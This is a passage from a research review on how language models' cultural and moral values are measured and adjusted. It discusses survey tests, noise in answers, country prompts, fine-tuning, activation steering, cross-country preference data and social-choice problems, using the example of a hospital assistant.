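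A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. Ramezani and Xu took thousands of short scenarios that English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain had labelled right or wrong, and searched for a direction in the activations that separates the two kinds of scenario. In the best case, this direction sorted about 82% of new scenarios correctly.

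Next, they gave the models 1,818 everyday situations from 75 countries and asked whether the behaviour was acceptable. In one, a guest gives her host flowers with both hands, which is fine in Lebanon. For each situation, they measured how closely the model's activations pointed in the "right" direction. The instruction-tuned Llama-2 13B leaned more toward rejecting an acceptable custom when it matched that direction less closely (a correlation of −0.55), and was more likely to approve unacceptable behaviour that matched it more closely (0.59). The link was usually stronger after instruction tuning. In Mistral, for example, the correlation for acceptable customs went from −0.50 to −0.70. The Gemma-2 models showed little or no link, apart from a modest one in the tuned 9B version.

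Customs from South Asia, Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa matched the direction least. This is consistent with the idea that a model applies an English-speaking standard of morality to foreign manners, but the test didn't say which country each situation came from. A model that isn't told the guest is in Lebanon has little choice but to use a general standard. A second test did name the culture, and in most of the tuned models, the correct answers that the model missed still matched the direction less well than those it got right.

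Ramezani and Xu also added the "right" direction to the activations. This made Llama-2 13B better at the task overall, but also more likely to approve of unacceptable behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model approving more often in general. They did not look for a comparable direction based on, say, Indian moral judgments, so the study can't show that the problem is specifically Western ethics. Any single standard of right and wrong may interfere with judging other people's customs.

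### Three assumptions behind the survey test

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) is the most thorough critique of survey tests. It examines three assumptions behind these tests, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

#### Stability

If a model has cultural values, trivial changes to a question shouldn't alter its answer much. Khan and colleagues took 180 questions collected by Durmus and colleagues and reversed the order of the options, or had the model reply with a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their data. Changing a question's format could therefore shift a model's answer more than people's answers typically differ between countries.

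They also gave the models a hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in pairs with contrasting cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated which applicant they preferred. Asking for reasons before the rating shifted the preference between long-term and short-term orientation by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1, but shifted the preference on power distance by only 0.015. Some results are evidently much more robust to such changes than others, and a single run wouldn't show which.

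*Measuring the Machine* gives an older example from 2022, when Google's LaMDA answered a question about family differently depending on whether the question used "important", "not important" or "unimportant".

#### Extrapolation

A test with a few questions is useful only if agreement with a culture on some issues predicts agreement on others. Khan and colleagues had language models answer Hofstede's questionnaire as if they were people from 65 countries. They grouped the countries by all six of Hofstede's dimensions, then by every smaller set of them. The groupings based on only one or two dimensions resembled the six-dimension grouping hardly better than chance.

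The same was true of the human data, so this is as much a problem with Hofstede's dimensions as with the models. A single question can be even more misleading. In *Measuring the Machine*, an early Google model's answers about having homosexual neighbours were closest to those of Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those of the Netherlands, the reverse of the usual finding.

#### Steerability

Khan and colleagues tested whether a prompt can make a model answer like people from a given country. With a prompt from earlier research, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from human answers as the countries' answers were from each other. With a prompt that a program had optimised using examples of human answers, the ratio fell to 1.94. They conclude that people in other countries are a better guide to a country's opinions than a model prompted to answer like people from that country.

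The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because it measures single answers against national averages. Suppose two countries average 0.50 and 0.55, a gap of 0.05, on a four-point question rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A model can only answer 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, so its best answer, 0.67, is 0.17 from the first country and 0.12 from the second. A model that always chose the best available answer could therefore still get a ratio well above 1. This might explain a good part of the 1.94, but probably not the 6.14, since the optimised prompt was limited to the same answers.

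The last experiment by Khan and colleagues shows how the answer options can create a result. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues also found unequal preferences when the model had to choose, but when they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o picked it every time, for all pairs of 11 countries. Bigman and Gray raised the same objection to the Moral Machine, and it applies equally to models.

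### How much of an answer is noise?

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put a number on the instability. In August 2026 they reported on the ten map questions and 12 models. Three were commercial: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and its smaller version GPT-4o-mini. The other nine were Mistral-7B, Llama3.1-8B, Phi3-Mini, Gemma2-2B, Yi-6B, three sizes of Qwen2.5, and AceGPT-7B, which its developers trained for Arabic. For each model and question, they measured three standard deviations:

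- Seed noise is how much the answer varies over ten runs with an identical prompt.
- Prompt noise is how much it varies over 30 wordings, with ten descriptions of the respondent in each of three tones (neutral, friendly and combative).
- The signal is how much the average answers of the different models vary on that question.

The noise-to-signal ratio is then:

ratio = (seed noise + prompt noise) / signal

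If seed noise is 0.3, prompt noise is 0.9 and the signal is 1.0, the ratio of total noise to signal is 1.2. When the ratio is above 1, asking a question once can't reliably distinguish the model from the group average. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 model–question pairs (42%), with a maximum of 5.56. GPT-4o exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions and GPT-4o-mini on only two, so the larger model was not more reliable.

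The 42% figure depends on some debatable choices. Adding the two kinds of noise gives an upper bound on the total. If they are independent, they are usually combined as √(0.3² + 0.9²) = 0.95, which would put the invented example below the threshold. But Nguyen and Ahmad could not vary the seed for Claude, so they recorded its seed noise as zero, which understates it. Averaging over many wordings, as Tao and colleagues did, also removes some of the noise that a single question would have.

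However, averaging across wordings doesn't help if they all share a tone. Changing only the tone moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11 map units but moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4, about as far as GPT-4o was from the average country in Tao and colleagues' study.

#### When a model won't answer

Llama3.1-8B refused the questions about homosexuality and abortion in all 30 wordings, and AceGPT-7B always refused the one about national pride. Nguyen and Ahmad excluded these three of the 120 possible model-question pairs because counting a constant refusal as an answer with no variation would have made the models look perfectly stable. They also left both models off the map, which requires answers to all ten questions.

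The missing answers aren't random, because developers train models to be careful on sensitive topics, and those are often the topics that separate cultures on the map. As a result, the one model in the group built for Arabic speakers has no position on the map. Rewording a question until the model answers can change the measurement. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" instead of how important God is, that question became the noisiest of the ten. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the survey questions with scenarios and converts the results back to the survey's scales, so that a probability of 0.25 becomes 3.25 on a scale from 1 to 10. This may reduce refusals, but people never answered those scenarios.

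#### Why the Western tilt survives

All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map, including the Chinese ones, fell in the self-expression half. This is consistent with the noise result, because they measure signal as the difference between models. If all models leaned the same way by almost the same amount, the signal would be close to zero and the noise-to-signal ratio very large, even though the shared lean was real.

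But "Western" only loosely describes the models' positions, since a model can be in the self-expression half of the map without resembling a country such as Finland. On the traditional-secular axis, the models range from −1.72, on the traditional side, to 3.96, above the top of the published chart. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are about 3.1 units apart, further than GPT-4o was from the average country in the earlier study.

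### What a position on the map supports

A model's position on the map can show which way its answers lean, but not which country it is closest to. Several teams, testing different models, have found that most models' answers lean toward self-expression when these ten questions are asked in English in a neutral tone. Tao and colleagues put GPT-4o 0.20 units from Finland and 0.21 from Andorra, but when Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the test, GPT-4o landed about 0.45 units from the reference position they took from that study.

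Comparisons between models are more reliable than Khan and colleagues' results might suggest, if the test has enough questions and varies them systematically. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models scenarios in which both options were legitimate, and varied the topic and the role the model had to play. They also tested 11 of the models with a Russian translation and a different randomness setting. Scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale, but the models stayed in much the same order. Such a test may therefore reliably show that one model leans further toward self-expression than another, even if their individual scores are unreliable.

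A model's position also doesn't show what caused it. Tao and colleagues suggested that the causes could be English prompts, skewed training text and the values of American developers. The Chinese models in Nguyen and Ahmad's study weaken the case for the last two, but every model in that study answered in English, so prompts in Chinese might have changed the Chinese models' positions.

### Do survey answers predict what a model does?

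People's answers to the World Values Survey correlate with some real behaviour. Tao and colleagues warn against assuming the same of language models, and later evidence mostly supports this warning.

*Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) tested whether a model's measured values predict how it rates actions. In one scenario, a person's spouse suggests moving their elderly parents into the home, and the person either prepares a room or proposes a nearby care facility. Didenko and colleagues, who review this work, put the correlations at roughly 0.1 to 0.3, with some of them negative. Even a correlation of 0.3 explains only 9% of the variation. They cite another study in which models' stated values correlated below 0.3 with what they did in a donation task. In a third study, the typical correlation between a model's questionnaire answers and its free-text responses to situations was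 0.04.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found only a weak match between the values that ten models declared in a questionnaire and those they acted on in scenarios. The 47 people in the study showed a similar gap. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found that models' value preferences were inconsistent between shorter and longer responses.

Some researchers now directly test the advice models give. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas from users in ten countries. Pourdavood rewrote his survey questions as requests for help, for example from a father whose son has just come out as gay, and added a sentence saying which of 12 countries the user was writing from. Claude changed its tone somewhat but hardly changed the position behind its advice. Another copy of Claude scored the advice, which could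 have hidden a bias, but a human rater agreed closely with its scores on a sample of 40 replies.

GPT-4o's position on the map shifted far when Tao and colleagues told it to be Jordanian, while Claude's advice didn't change when a user merely mentioned a country. The two studies used different models, which may explain part of the contrast. But telling a model to imitate someone is different from asking it for help, and patients' families will mostly ask for help. A hospital choosing an assistant would therefore learn more by sending it messages like the son's, in several wordings and languages, than by looking up its position on the map.

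## Can a language model be made to follow the values of a given culture?

An engineer whose hospital's assistant leans toward another culture's values can try to correct it by naming a country in the prompt, training the model further on suitable examples, or altering its activations while it runs. Each method can move a model's answers closer to those of a chosen population. But they usually close only part of the gap, and they often make some answers worse.

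### Naming a country

Different ways of mentioning a country in a prompt have quite different effects. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey. They used 13 language-country pairs, such as Arabic and Jordan, and asked each question in four ways.

They then measured the gap between each answer and the answers of people in that country. When the options have an order, the gap is the average number of steps between the model's answer and people's answers, divided by the largest possible number of steps. The table shows how much each prompt narrowed the gap, compared with asking in English without naming a country.

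| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language, no country named | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| "I am from Jordan." | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| "Answer as if you are from Jordan." | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?" | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

The initial gap between GPT-5.4's answers and those of the right country was 0.343. Asking it to predict someone's answer closed about a fifth of that gap, while telling it where the user came from closed only 2%. This is a problem for the hospital, because a patient may well mention her country but is unlikely to ask the assistant to predict a survey answer. The models' answers also changed much more than they improved. GPT-5.4's predictions differed from its original answers by 0.261 on average, but were only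 0.073 closer to the right country's answers.

Prediction worked best for countries that differ from the English-speaking world in obvious ways. Three of the four models gained the most for Jordan, and prediction also worked well for Egypt, India and China. For Britain, Canada and the United States, GPT-5.4 gained 0.025 at most, and Qwen got worse. Similarly, GPT-4o's default answers had almost exactly matched those of Finns, and the match weakened when it was told to answer as a Finn.

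All four models did best on religion and much worse on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 overestimated how much Indians trust their institutions and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report. It also overstated how optimistic Argentines and Colombians are about science. The models seem to reproduce the few widely known facts about a country but to be unreliable on the rest.

Choosing a model from the region didn't solve the problem. When asked to predict people's answers in the three Arabic-speaking countries, Jais, a model built for Arabic, moved slightly further from those answers (−0.022), while GPT-5.4 moved closer (+0.114). But Jais is small, so this is weak evidence about how a large Arabic model would do.

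A more detailed prompt can help a model follow a culture's values. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* compares a prompt that only names the country with one that gives a written profile of that country's average survey answers. The profile generally worked better, especially for Vietnam and India, though neither prompt brought the Llama model's answers significantly closer to people's. But the test scenarios are based on ten questions from the same survey, so the profile reveals part of the expected answer.

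### Too little variety

The gap in the table doesn't measure whether a model reproduces the disagreement within a country. The study's 21,008 answers work out to one for each combination of model, question, country and prompt, and a single answer can't show a spread of opinion. A single answer also leaves some gap unless everyone in the country agrees. If people divide evenly among four ordered options, the best single answer is one step away from theirs on average, a gap of 0.33. Some of GPT-5.4's remaining gap of 0.270 must therefore be unavoidable, but the published averages don't show how much.

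*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to value questionnaires with those of models playing members of the same communities. Giving a model someone's age, gender and ethnicity as well as nationality brought its answers closer to people's. But the models' answers still varied less from one demographic group to another than people's did.

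That variation matters because demographic groups within a culture differed almost as much as cultures did. The average difference on Schwartz's values was 0.306 between groups in the same culture and 0.354 between cultures. The models also resembled adults under 45 more than older ones. In nearly every culture, they were closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what participants themselves valued. A model playing a Japanese patient may therefore express a stereotype that Japanese people hold of one another rather than their own values.

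### Training on survey answers

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it might teach a model things about a culture that a prompt can't bring out. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) fine-tuned two models that anyone can download, the Polish Bielik (11 billion parameters) and the Chinese Qwen3 (4 billion). They defined 63 profiles by country, sex, age and education, using survey respondents from China, Slovakia and the United States. Slovaks stood in for Poles, whom this round of the survey did not cover.

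The test was a single question, "How important is God in your life, from 1 to 10?" Each model answered it 100 times for each profile, so the gap between its answers and people's takes the spread of answers into account. Before training, Bielik answered 5 in 90% of its runs as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium education, while 37% of real men in that group answered 10. Qwen did worst on the Chinese profiles, where its answers were far more religious than those of real Chinese people.

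For each model, the researchers took the five profiles with the clearest mismatch, all American for Bielik and all Chinese for Qwen. They trained the model on those groups' answers to at least 200 other survey questions, leaving out everything about religion. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that freezes the model's existing parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. Training took less than 15 minutes per model.

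| Profiles | Change in gap, Bielik (trained on Americans) | Change in gap, Qwen (trained on Chinese) |
|---|---|---|
| The five used in training | −0.058 | +0.082 |
| Others from the same country | +0.008 | +0.085 |
| Slovaks | −0.032 | −0.001 |
| The third country | +0.077 (Chinese) | −0.047 (Americans) |

Bielik's gap for the five American profiles shrank by 16.8%, and all five improved, so training on one set of survey questions helped with another question from the same survey. But the gap for Chinese profiles grew by 50.2% on average. Bielik's five worst profiles had all been American before training, and afterward they were all older Chinese people. Qwen got worse even for the people it was trained on.

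Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that fine-tuning moved the bias from one culture to another. It also seems to have increased the overall error slightly. In their figures, with each group weighted by its number of profiles, the average gap across all 63 profiles rose by about 6% for Bielik and 5% for Qwen.

They believe that Bielik learned something transferable about Americans, and that Qwen failed because it is smaller or because earlier safety training had made it less likely to call God unimportant. A simpler explanation is that both models learned to choose higher numbers in general. Bielik gave higher answers for Chinese people as well as Americans, but learning what Americans are like should not have changed its answers for Chinese people. Qwen, trained only on Chinese answers, also moved further up the scale for Chinese profiles, when it should have moved down.

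The training answers may also have been a poor choice. For each question, the model saw only the most common answer in the group, so it learned nothing about the people who disagreed.

### Training on invented conversations

People learn their culture mostly from one another, without filling in questionnaires. Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025), in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, tried to imitate this with simulated conversations. Their method has four steps:

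1. GPT-4 adapts everyday social situations to a culture, for instance by moving a scene from a London bar to a teahouse in Suzhou.
2. Two copies of a large model, Llama 3.1 70B, play the people in the scene. Each has a private goal, such as making sure that a research project reflects the university's priorities.
3. GPT-4 discards poor conversations, and a model writes down the intention behind each remark and any cultural expectation it reflects, such as humility toward someone older.
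4. A smaller model trains on both the conversations and the intentions.

The researchers tested seven small models on 44 World Values Survey questions about social values and norms. Each model played 1,000 respondents from each of Britain, China, Germany, Mexico and Japan. Six of the seven came closer to people's answers on average, while Qwen2.5 7B got slightly worse. Llama 3.1 8B improved most, giving the same answer as the person it was playing 39.7% of the time, up from 31.6%.

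For whole countries, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the model's distribution of answers, P, matches people's, Q:

divergence = Σ P ln(P/Q)

Training reduced Llama's average divergence from 0.601 to 0.511. For comparison, a model that splits its answers evenly between two options has a divergence of about 0.61 if people split 92 to 8, and about 0.51 if they split 90 to 10. The trained model's answers were therefore still far from those of the people it was imitating.

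The content of the conversations seems to matter, since replacing them with dialogues about mathematics lowered the divergence only to 0.582. The intentions alone had no effect and the conversations alone lowered the divergence to 0.570, so most of the gain came from combining them. Models also improved when they answered in Chinese, German, Spanish or Japanese, although all the training was in English.

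The training used no survey answers, so this is a fairer test than one that trains and tests on the same questions. But it isn't fully independent, because the instructions to the role-playing models described each culture using Hofstede's dimensions and the Inglehart–Welzel map, and the map comes from the same survey programme as the test.

The quality of the training conversations also depended on Llama 70B, which played Chinese and Mexican characters based on whatever its own training data contained about them. Shailya and colleagues' generated Indian consultations show that such conversations can drift toward American habits. This may help explain why Llama 8B improved most for Germany, by 0.178, and least for China, by 0.050. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the data may contain stereotypes and suggest using conversations between real people.

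### Steering the model from inside

Activation steering changes the model's activations but not its prompt or parameters. Ramezani and Xu did this by adding a direction for "right". *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* applies the same idea to the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map.

The researchers first wrote scenarios with two options, one for each end of an axis. In one, a company wants to replace religious holidays with days off that employees choose themselves, and the model has to support or oppose the plan. They recorded the activations for the scenario followed by the secular option, then for the same scenario followed by the traditional one. Subtracting the second from the first and averaging over many scenarios gives a list of numbers, v, that represents the direction from traditional to secular. While the model is answering a new question,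 a program changes its activations h in a few layers to:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α should make the model more secular and a negative one more traditional. If the activations had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for the secular options and (1, 2) for the traditional ones, v would be the difference, (2, −1). With α = 0.2, the program would add 0.4 to the first number and subtract 0.2 from the second.

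The researchers tried this on three small models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam as targets. Steering worked in both directions, but increasing α beyond about 0.5 or 0.6 had no further effect. Combining steering with a country profile in the prompt brought all three models closer, on average, to people in the target countries than either method did alone. Some of this success is to be expected, because the researchers chose α to bring each model as close as possible to the target country on a separate set of scenarios.

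#### Two axes that move together

The main difficulty, which the researchers call entanglement, was that steering a model along one axis also moved it along the other. A one-unit shift along one axis came with a shift along the other of 0.72 units for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen. Suppose the engineer only wants her assistant to show more respect for parents and authority. Steering it toward traditional values would probably also move it toward survival values, which on this map include disapproval of homosexuality and distrust of other people.

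The study points out that the two axes are also linked among people, with a correlation of 0.474 across countries, so the models may have learned a real pattern, but they seem to have exaggerated it. If countries vary about equally on both axes, a country that is one unit higher on one axis is on average only 0.47 units higher on the second. The models moved considerably more than that on the second axis. The correlation between countries also doesn't justify changing both values in a particular assistant, since many countries don't fit the pattern.

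Adding the country profile reduced the entanglement, most of all for Llama, where it fell to 0.53. The entanglement stayed highest in workplace scenarios. Steering also made the models less accurate on a general-knowledge test. In the worst case, Gemma's score fell from 60.8% to 53.0% with steering and a profile. The study describes the drop as moderate, but a hospital would probably not accept it. All three models had only 3 or 4 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

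### Does matching a survey change what a model does?

Suppose one of these methods made a model answer the survey exactly as a given woman in Seoul does. Yao and colleagues provide a way to estimate how much that would help. Their participants filled in Schwartz's questionnaire, then chose realistic situations that they thought revealed their culture's values. For each, they ranked the values that mattered and wrote what they would do.

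The questionnaire hardly predicted these rankings. When two values had different priorities in a situation, a person's questionnaire put them in the right order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the mismatch may come from the method, because a language model had to translate the values people named into Schwartz's ten. But priorities also changed with the topic. Conformity ranked above self-direction in questions about law, rights and social justice (0.201 to 0.153), but below it in questions about personal life choices (0.115 to 0.361). No single profile can produce both orders, so a model that matched someone's questionnaire could still give them advice they would reject.

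*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* examines the advice models give when someone names a country, using dilemmas such as an arranged marriage or an eldest child's wish to live abroad. Two other language models scored 840 pieces of advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than survey answers from the same countries. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. For Japan, the advice was 0.43 points more collectivist than the survey answers, which the study attributes to an outdated stereotype.

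These figures depend on which survey questions served as the benchmark, and the study's list of those questions seems to contain a mistake. It gives question 75 as the measure of views on gender and question 31 as the measure of obedience. Wedgwood and colleagues, who use the same round of the survey, list question 75 under trust in institutions and question 31 under gender equality. Either the question numbers are misprints or the study compared advice about a wife's career with people's trust in institutions. Until someone checks, neither the 0.76 nor the Japanese result is strong evidence.

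Comparisons that don't need the benchmark are more reliable. Adding a sentence such as "I am from India" made all three models' advice more collectivist, Gemini's most of all. This differs from Pourdavood's finding that Claude hardly changed its position when users mentioned a country, though he tested an older version of Claude. Also writing in the user's own language made Claude's advice a little more collectivist and Gemini's a little more individualist, by about 0.14 points each. The two AI judges agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.575, so differences this small are uncertain.

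All three models also appear in the prompting study, with a slightly newer version of Claude. Gemini's survey answers adapted most when the user named a country, and GPT-5.4's adapted least. In the advice study, Gemini's advice was the least individualist and GPT-5.4's the most. Yet GPT-5.4 predicted survey answers nearly as well as Gemini. Three models are far too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that a hospital should test what the assistant does when a user mentions her country, rather than how well it can describe that country.

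### Learning from preferences in five countries

Developers usually shape a chatbot's behaviour by asking people to choose between several replies to the same message, then training the model to produce replies like the chosen ones. If the people came from many countries, the model might learn what each of them prefers, but only if the replies they see differ in ways that matter to them. For example, when someone writes that she is struggling with a loss, some people would want a reply that speaks to her faith, and others a secular one. If every reply on offer is secular, their choices can't show this difference.

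In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among replies to messages, where the replies were written to express different values. In all five countries, preferences varied widely and centred near the middle of the range. The researchers then gave the same messages to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' replies expressed secular and self-expressive values, which matched the preferences of only 41% of people. When a model wrote four replies to a message, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time.

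To fix this, the researchers asked one model to write four replies at once and to make them represent diverse values. This raised the share of sets that included a traditional reply to 60%. Each reply now depended on the others, instead of being written without seeing them.

To test whether more varied replies help training, they took messages from PRISM, an earlier collection of human preferences, and tried to teach two Llama models each of the four values at the ends of the map's axes. With ordinary sets of replies, the fine-tuned models expressed the intended value better than the original models about half the time, no better than chance. With more varied sets, they did so about 70 to 90% of the time. Because GPT-4o both chose the preferred replies for training and judged the results, the experiment shows that a model can learn a value when the training replies differ in how much they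 express it, but not that it learned what people in India or Brazil want.

The researchers then used the same technique to collect choices from real people. Their Community Alignment dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and two thirds of them are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 messages, so a developer can see where people in one country disagree instead of averaging their choices.

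Choices between replies are still an indirect measure of values. Yao and colleagues examined the reasons people gave in PRISM for preferring a reply, using only conversations about values or controversial subjects. Agreement with the reply's values came up in 11.4% of the explanations, helpfulness in 55.7% and accuracy in 29.5%. Among the pairs of replies whose values differed most, the share mentioning values was 10.4%, no higher than among pairs that differed moderately. But people may call a reply helpful because it shares their values. Community Alignment includes written reasons for 44% of its comparisons, so researchers could check whether its more varied replies led people to think more about values.

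### What OpenAI allows a country to change

Even if an engineer can make a model follow local values, its developer may not want it to. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, allows local adaptation within limits. In products such as ChatGPT, this adaptation may override only "guidelines", the defaults that are easiest to override, except to comply with the law.

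A law could require ChatGPT to depart from one of the higher principles, but even a widely followed custom could not. The same document commits OpenAI to protecting "individuals' privacy" in their dealings with AI. This wording treats privacy as belonging to the individual, and families in a community where it belongs to the household might disagree.

According to OpenAI's *Our approach to localization*, governments ask to adapt the best available model to their own circumstances, not merely to have it translated. Its example is a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that includes the local curriculum and teaching methods. This is a fairly easy case, because few people would see a curriculum as a threat to anyone's rights.

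*Our approach to the Model Spec* says OpenAI doesn't train its models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, because that would leave the company "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But the company already makes some broad moral judgments when it decides which principles local values may not override. It makes fewer of them than it might, and it publishes them, so people can at least object.

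It is hard to tell how much such documents affect a model's cultural leanings. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* suggests that Claude's individualist advice reflects the principles Anthropic uses in training, which stress personal autonomy. But GPT-5.4, which OpenAI trained under different rules, gave advice that was just as individualist.

### What the hospital would still lack

Language models have a large advantage in grounding over the formal models and the learned reward functions, because nobody has to list the acts in advance or decide that telling the son scores 0.2 on privacy. An engineer can describe any situation in words and get a judgment on whether it respects a patient's privacy. But nobody chose the meaning of privacy the model uses, which comes from its training text. Country prompts, LoRA and steering can all change the model's answer without showing whether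 they changed that meaning or only how much privacy counts.

The other parts vary more between methods. A steering direction represents a value explicitly, and a researcher can measure its effect, but two directions are too few to represent a culture. A prompt is easy to read, but it is hard to see which stereotypes it evokes in the model. There is plenty of evidence, most of it from the World Values Survey. Community Alignment is a better source for a chatbot because its participants judge actual replies, but it covers only five countries.

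None of the methods has a rule for handling disagreement within a culture. A model told to answer as a Jordanian usually gives the answer it predicts is typical. The studies also didn't ask people whether they would accept the behaviour of a model adapted to their culture. The steering study came closest. To check its scenarios, it gave 65 people in Vietnam both the survey questions and matching scenarios, but it didn't ask them to judge the steered models. Their survey answers were significantly related to their choices in the scenarios for six of the ten values.

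Yao and colleagues found that people's rankings of values were most alike when they came from the same culture and concerned the same topic, and less alike across topics even within a culture. A more direct approach for the hospital would therefore be for the engineer to ask local patients and relatives to rank what matters in a few cases of serious illness, and put their rankings and reasons into the prompt. These should be a better guide to other cases of serious illness than a national survey, though probably a poor one for questions about marriage or work. She would need to include the minority's rankings as well as the majority's, and then show the assistant's replies to people who had not taken part.

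## Whose values count within a culture, and when should a system refuse to follow them?

Suppose the engineer has asked local patients and relatives to rank what matters in serious illness, and they disagree. She should expect this, since more than 93% of the variation in attitudes toward AI lies within countries, and values seem to vary similarly. But the assistant can send the son only one reply, so somebody's view has to prevail.

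### One rule, two rules or a question

An invented example shows how much a culture's average can help. Two countries have equal populations, and everyone prefers option A or option B. In the first country 55% prefer A, and in the second 45% do.

| How the system chooses | People who get the option they prefer |
|---|---|
| One rule for both countries | 50% |
| A separate rule for each country, set by its majority | 55% |
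| Each person's own answer | Nearly everyone |

Adapting to each country gains five percentage points and still gives 45% of people the wrong option. Adaptation helps more when countries differ more, though perhaps less than one would expect. In the jobs survey, 43% of Finns and 82% of Filipinos were worried. If the same percentages preferred option A, one rule for both countries would satisfy an average of 62.5% of people, and separate rules would satisfy 69.5%. Asking each person could add another 30 points, even though these two countries are at opposite ends of the range.

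People also seem to want to be asked about their culture. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute's *People Shaping AI* describes a forum in November 2025 in which 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents after reading balanced briefings and questioning experts. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, participants in both countries preferred culturally tailored agents to standardised ones, but they wanted the agent to learn about their culture from what they told it rather than infer it from their location or language.

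Asking people what they want is enough only when the choice affects nobody else. If a mother doesn't want her son to know about her illness and he wants to know, asking them both won't resolve the conflict. Letting the patient decide, as medicine usually does, is itself a rule about whose preference counts. Other choices inevitably affect several people. A hospital needs a default for unconscious patients, and a kidney can go to only one person. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses kidney allocation and charitable food distribution to study how a system could combine conflicting preferences.

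### Combining preferences that conflict

A majority vote is the obvious method for a shared choice, and with two options it works well. With three it can fail to produce a winner. Suppose a hospital has to choose one policy for bad news, and its patients fall into three groups of equal size:

- The first group would tell the patient first, or failing that tell patient and family together, and likes telling the family first least.
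- The second would tell them together, or failing that the family first, and likes telling the patient first least.
- The third would tell the family first, or failing that the patient first, and likes telling them together least.

Two thirds of a hospital's patients prefer "patient first" to "together", two thirds prefer "together" to "family first", and two thirds prefer "family first" to "patient first". Whichever option the hospital picks, two thirds of its patients would prefer one specific alternative.

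The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this kind of trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* sets out the conditions he thought a procedure for combining rankings should meet:

1. It can handle any rankings that people might have.
2. If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group's ranking.
3. There is no single person whose preferences always decide the result.
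4. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
5. The result is a ranking and never goes round in a circle.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no procedure meets all five conditions except in the simplest cases, such as a choice between two options.

A designer therefore has to give up at least one condition, and sometimes this does little harm. The hospital's three options form a scale from less to more family involvement, with "together" in the middle. If all patients have a favourite point on the scale and like options less the further they are from it, majority voting never produces a cycle. The third group breaks this pattern because it likes both ends better than the middle. If the engineer finds hardly anyone like that in her survey, she can give up the first condition and hold a vote.

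Developers of chatbots usually give up the fourth condition, perhaps without noticing. When they train a model on people's choices between replies, the standard method ranks the replies as a Borda count would, according to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026). With three options, a Borda count gives each voter's favourite two points, the second choice one and the last none. Suppose 55 of 100 patients rank the options in the order "patient first", "together", "family first", and the other 45 rank them "together", "family first", "patient first".

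| Option | Points with three options | Points without "family first" |
|---|---|---|
| Patient first | 110 | 55 |
| Together | 145 | 45 |
| Family first | 45 | (not offered) |

"Together" wins, although 55% of patients like "patient first" best. If the hospital drops "family first", the winner changes to "patient first", even though everybody thought "family first" was worse than "together" and nobody changed their mind. A developer can therefore change which good reply wins by changing which bad replies are in the comparison. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls the training objective a "hidden ballot box" and lists insensitivity to majorities among its faults. That insensitivity may be good in this example, because "together" is nobody's last choice. But the hospital should choose such a compromise openly, not get it as a side effect of the training method.

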